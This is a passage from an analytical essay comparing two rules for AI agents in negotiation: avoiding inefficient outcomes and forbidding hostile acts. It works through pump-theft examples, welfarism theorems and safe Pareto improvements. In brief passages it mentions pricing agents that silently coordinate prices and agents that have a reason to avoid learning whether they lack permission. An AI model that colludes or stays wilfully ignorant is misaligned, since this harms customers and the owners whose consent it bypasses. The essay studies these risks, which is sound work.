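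| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

No trial can show how the same patient would have done on two treatments, so the results give only a range for the share of patients who would benefit from a switch. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing.

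Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by the average value of their results, which can never produce a circle. If we use the ranks as values, all three treatments average 3.5. But averaging lets one person's gain offset another's loss. If we averaged over A and B, B's theft of the pump would count as beneficial, because B gains 100 and A loses only 40.

Keeping the default fixed also prevents the circle. If doctors compare every treatment with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients and weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds, so strong antibiotics do less harm. The circle arises when the default moves, as it would if a rule told an agent to compare each new plan with the one before it.

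An auditor who wants to measure counterfactual harm lacks the same information as the doctors. Suppose the default works for 70% of people and the agent's decision works for 60%. The share of people who do badly under the agent's decision but would have done well under the default could be anything from 10% to 40%. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent's behaviour can reveal only a range for the harm it believes it causes. The formula in their theorem, as printed, would give 30–60% here, but that is the range for the share of people who do well either way.

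### When the two rules collide

So far, each rule has failed to forbid something that the other forbids. One rule can also require what the other forbids. Suppose A's pump is again worth 40 to her and 100 to B, but A is away for the summer and nobody can reach her. B takes the pump from her shed and leaves 70 in its place. A ends with 70 instead of 40, and B ends with 30 instead of nothing. If the only alternative is to leave the pump idle, a rule against inefficient outcomes requires B's agent to take it. A rule against hostile acts forbids this, because A has not consented. An agreed sale at 70 would satisfy both rules, so they conflict here only because no sale is possible.

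A method of judging outcomes is welfarist if it depends only on how well off each person is. Many people also care about other things, such as whether a punishment fits the crime or whether rewards go to those who deserve them. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove that any method that gives weight to such things must sometimes rank one outcome above another even though everybody prefers the second.

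The pump illustrates the proof. B can either buy the pump from A for 70 or take it and leave 70. A ends with 70 and B with 30 either way, and suppose neither minds how it came about. A method may rank the sale higher because A agreed to it. Now suppose that taking the pump also saves each of them a little time haggling, so both end up slightly better off than with the sale. If the saving is too small to outweigh consent, the method still ranks the sale higher, even though A and B would both prefer the taking.

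The proof assumes that the method is continuous in some good that everybody wants, so a very small change in the amount of that good cannot make the method's score jump. The theorem does not apply to a method that uses consent only to break exact ties, because even the smallest saving would then take priority over consent. But few people who object to theft think consent matters so little.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) published a comment under the same title. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) say that the three accept the theorem for a single society whose members have given preferences, but object that welfarism usually means the stronger claim that the same formula should apply whatever people's preferences are. Extending the theorem that far requires further assumptions, including transitivity (if x ranks above y, and y above z, then x ranks above z) and independence,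 which limits the information that may affect how two outcomes compare.

For example, one country's traditions might lead it to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, while another's lead it to give priority to the worst off. Both formulas judge outcomes only by people's payoffs, so neither country has to reject an outcome that all its members prefer. But the choice of formula depends on tradition rather than payoffs.

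Kaplow and Shavell agree but consider this irrelevant to their purpose, because even within a single society, ordinary ideas of fairness depend on more than payoffs. They are right in the case of theft. Anyone who ranks the sale above the taking distinguishes between two outcomes with the same payoffs for the same people, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to rankings of outcomes, and a side constraint does not rank outcomes. An agent forbidden to take the pump can still accept that taking it would make both A and B better off. Nozick made a similar point about Sen's theorem in a passage that Mezzetti quotes, writing that rights "do not determine a social ordering" but restrict the alternatives from which society can choose.

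A rule that forbids the taking is therefore consistent, but if B's agent obeys it, the pump stands idle and the two neighbours together miss a gain of 60. The rule also protects A from B's mistakes, since B can only guess what the pump is worth to her. If it belonged to her grandfather and is worth 90 to her, taking it and leaving 70 makes her 20 worse off, while B still gains 30. An agent that may take anything it believes it has paid for will sometimes make this mistake, and its user has little reason to correct it.

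A could also avoid the problem by giving permission in advance. If she posts a notice on her shed allowing anyone to take the pump for 70, B commits no hostile act by doing so, and the two rules are then compatible.

### Forbidding some acts and measuring waste

Neither rule is adequate alone, but developers can forbid a narrow set of hostile acts outright and measure efficiency when they test agents. This suits the available evidence, because researchers can usually calculate waste only in tests but may still find hostile acts in logs of real business.

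Measuring efficiency also avoids blaming an agent for a single lost deal. Developers can average the results over thousands of interactions and compare them with the best the agents could have done given what they knew. In the sealed-offer game with private values, for example, even the best pair loses 15.6% of the possible gain without outside help, so a pair that loses 40% could have done better.

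The choice of opponents in the test matters a great deal. In the earlier example of two agents that can share 10, suppose nine in ten opponents always ask for 5 and the tenth always demands 8. An agent that accepts everything averages 4.7 and never loses a deal. An agent that accepts the demand for 8 only 60% of the time averages 4.62, and the two sides together average 9.6 instead of 10. The agent that accepts everything seems better on both measures.

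If the opponents can learn, the result reverses. They all demand at least 8 from the agent that accepts everything, leaving it with 2 or less. They ask the other agent for 5, and it loses no deals. Developers who test an agent only against fixed opponents may therefore train it to accept any demand, even if no rule tells it to. They also need to record what the agent's own user gets and include effects on customers and other outsiders, because otherwise a successful cartel will score very well.

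The ban on hostile acts is also hard to apply in practice because an agent is often unsure whether it has permission. An agent forbidden to do anything with even a slight chance of being hostile will get very little done, but if the ban covers only acts it knows to be hostile, it has a reason not to find out. A sensible rule would require it to ask the owner when in serious doubt. Asking will cause delays and lose some deals, and sometimes the permission will turn out to have been unnecessary.

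### Permissions that depend on the role

Consent to an act often depends on the role of whoever does it. A boxer may hit his opponent during a fight, but a referee may not. Similarly, a company can authorise an agent to test its security by breaking into its servers. If the agent then breaks into a supplier's server, it commits a hostile act, because the company cannot consent on the supplier's behalf.

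A role can also bring duties that address particular kinds of waste without requiring the agent to guarantee an efficient outcome. A pricing agent could be allowed to undercut a competitor but not to discuss prices with it, which would prevent an open cartel. A buying agent could be required to tell its user before it lets a deal lapse. Agents that fish in a shared lake could have a monthly quota.

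However, whoever writes these permissions can create an unjust role. Bruno could appoint an agent as Angela's overseer and authorise it to threaten her. The general ban on narrow hostile acts therefore has to override anything a role allows, unless the person targeted has agreed. Roles can also conflict. If one agent sets prices for a shop and represents it in a traders' association, it may have to share information in one role that it must not use in the other.

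Silent price coordination is hard to prevent under any of these arrangements. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested exchanged no messages, so a ban on discussing prices would not have affected them. Developers would have to detect the high prices in tests and change the agents' instructions or training.

### Safe Pareto improvements

All these rules can leave two agents in a deadlock. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to reduce the harm from such failures. The people on each side let their agents bargain much as they otherwise would, but arrange in advance to replace a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for everyone. For instance, two states that would otherwise fight over territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as a war would.

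*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how this could work between computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy and may also have a procedure for renegotiating. If both have one, each program works out what would happen if the two defaults played against each other. If that outcome is inefficient and both procedures select the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

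In the main example, two agents arrange a meeting for their users. The table shows what each time slot is worth to each user if both agents choose it.

| Slot | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents choose different slots, the users do not meet and both get 0. This happens when each agent insists on its own user's favourite slot. With renegotiation, the agents can switch to the third slot, which gives each user 1.

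The programs still have to agree on which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a shared method picks an outcome from the overlap. The researchers show that, under certain assumptions, neither side expects to lose by being willing to accept at least what it would get in its least favourable efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this guarantees each user at least 1.

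The guarantee can be very weak. When two agents divide 10, one efficient outcome gives everything to the first and another gives everything to the second. Each side's worst efficient payoff is therefore 0, which is what it gets without a deal. The agents might still agree on something better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Even in the meeting example, the improved outcome is off the Pareto frontier. Moving from the third slot to the first would give the first user 3 instead of 1 and leave the second user no worse off. If the agents tossed a coin between the first two slots, each user could expect 2. So the third slot still counts as conflict under the inefficiency definition, although it is better than no meeting.

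The improvement is also safe only compared with what the default strategies would have done. Without renegotiation, an agent that insists on its favourite slot may end up with 0, which gives it a reason to compromise. With renegotiation, it gets 3 if the other agent gives way and 1 if not. It would also get 1 by giving way to an agent that insists, so it has little reason to give way. If agents insist more often as a result, they may end up in the third slot in cases where one of them would previously have given way and the users would have had 4 between them.

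In their proof, DiGiovanni and colleagues address a related worry by assuming that each agent is certain the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They think this is plausible because a program that renegotiates behaves exactly as its default would unless both sides agree on an improvement. They also assume that an agent renegotiates if it expects to do equally well either way, that both sides take part, and that each program can read the other's code precisely.

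They acknowledge that this setting is idealised. They suggest that governments could do something similar by passing climate laws that take effect only if other countries' laws contain certain terms, and that blockchain contracts could carry out promises that depend on other contracts. This is harder for businesses that use language models, because they may not want to reveal how their agents work, and even a competitor who could inspect a model would find it much harder to predict than a short program.

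Clifton warns that better ways to make commitments could also encourage agents to commit to carrying out threats, and so increase the overall losses from conflict.

A related proposal is for developers to give an AI system what Clifton calls a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to something its overseer cares about. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds instead of hurting anyone, and if the bargaining failed, carrying out the threat would do no harm. But this would not stop people from making threats, and the victim might give in just as often. Surrogate goals can therefore reduce conflict under the inefficiency definition without reducing it under the hostile-act definition.

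### What each rule would make an agent do

The last two columns of this table show what an agent would have to do, or could do, in the main cases if it followed only one of the two rules. Unless a row says otherwise, only the parties named in it count.

| Case | Off the frontier? | Narrow hostile act? | Under a rule against inefficient outcomes | Under a rule against narrow hostile acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
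| A and B misjudge each other and leave the pump unsold | Yes | No | Must find a price that benefits both | May hold out |
| B steals the pump, which is worth more to B than to A | No | Yes | May steal it | Must leave it |
| Nobody can reach A, and B takes the pump and leaves 70 | No | Yes | Must take it | Must leave it |
| B seizes the pump and wrecks it | Yes | Yes | Must not do it | Must not do it |
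| An ultimatum wins territory without a fight | No | Yes | May make the threat; must give way to one | Must not make the threat; may resist one |
| One side demands 8 out of 10 and the other refuses | Yes | No | Must accept 2 | May refuse |
| Two hunters both catch hares | Yes | No | Must hunt stag if the other will | May hunt hare |
| An inventor and a manufacturer hold out over a licence | Yes | No | Must settle, even on poor terms | May wait |
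| Two sellers have a price war | Yes | No | Must stop undercutting | May undercut |
| The same price war, with buyers counted | No | No | May undercut | May undercut |
| Two sellers openly agree to charge 6 | No | No | Must keep to the agreement | May keep to it or leave |
| The same agreement, with buyers counted and able to bargain | Yes | No | Must make a bargain that includes the buyers | May keep to it or leave |
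| One runner secretly takes a banned but harmless drug | No | Yes | May take it | Must not take it |
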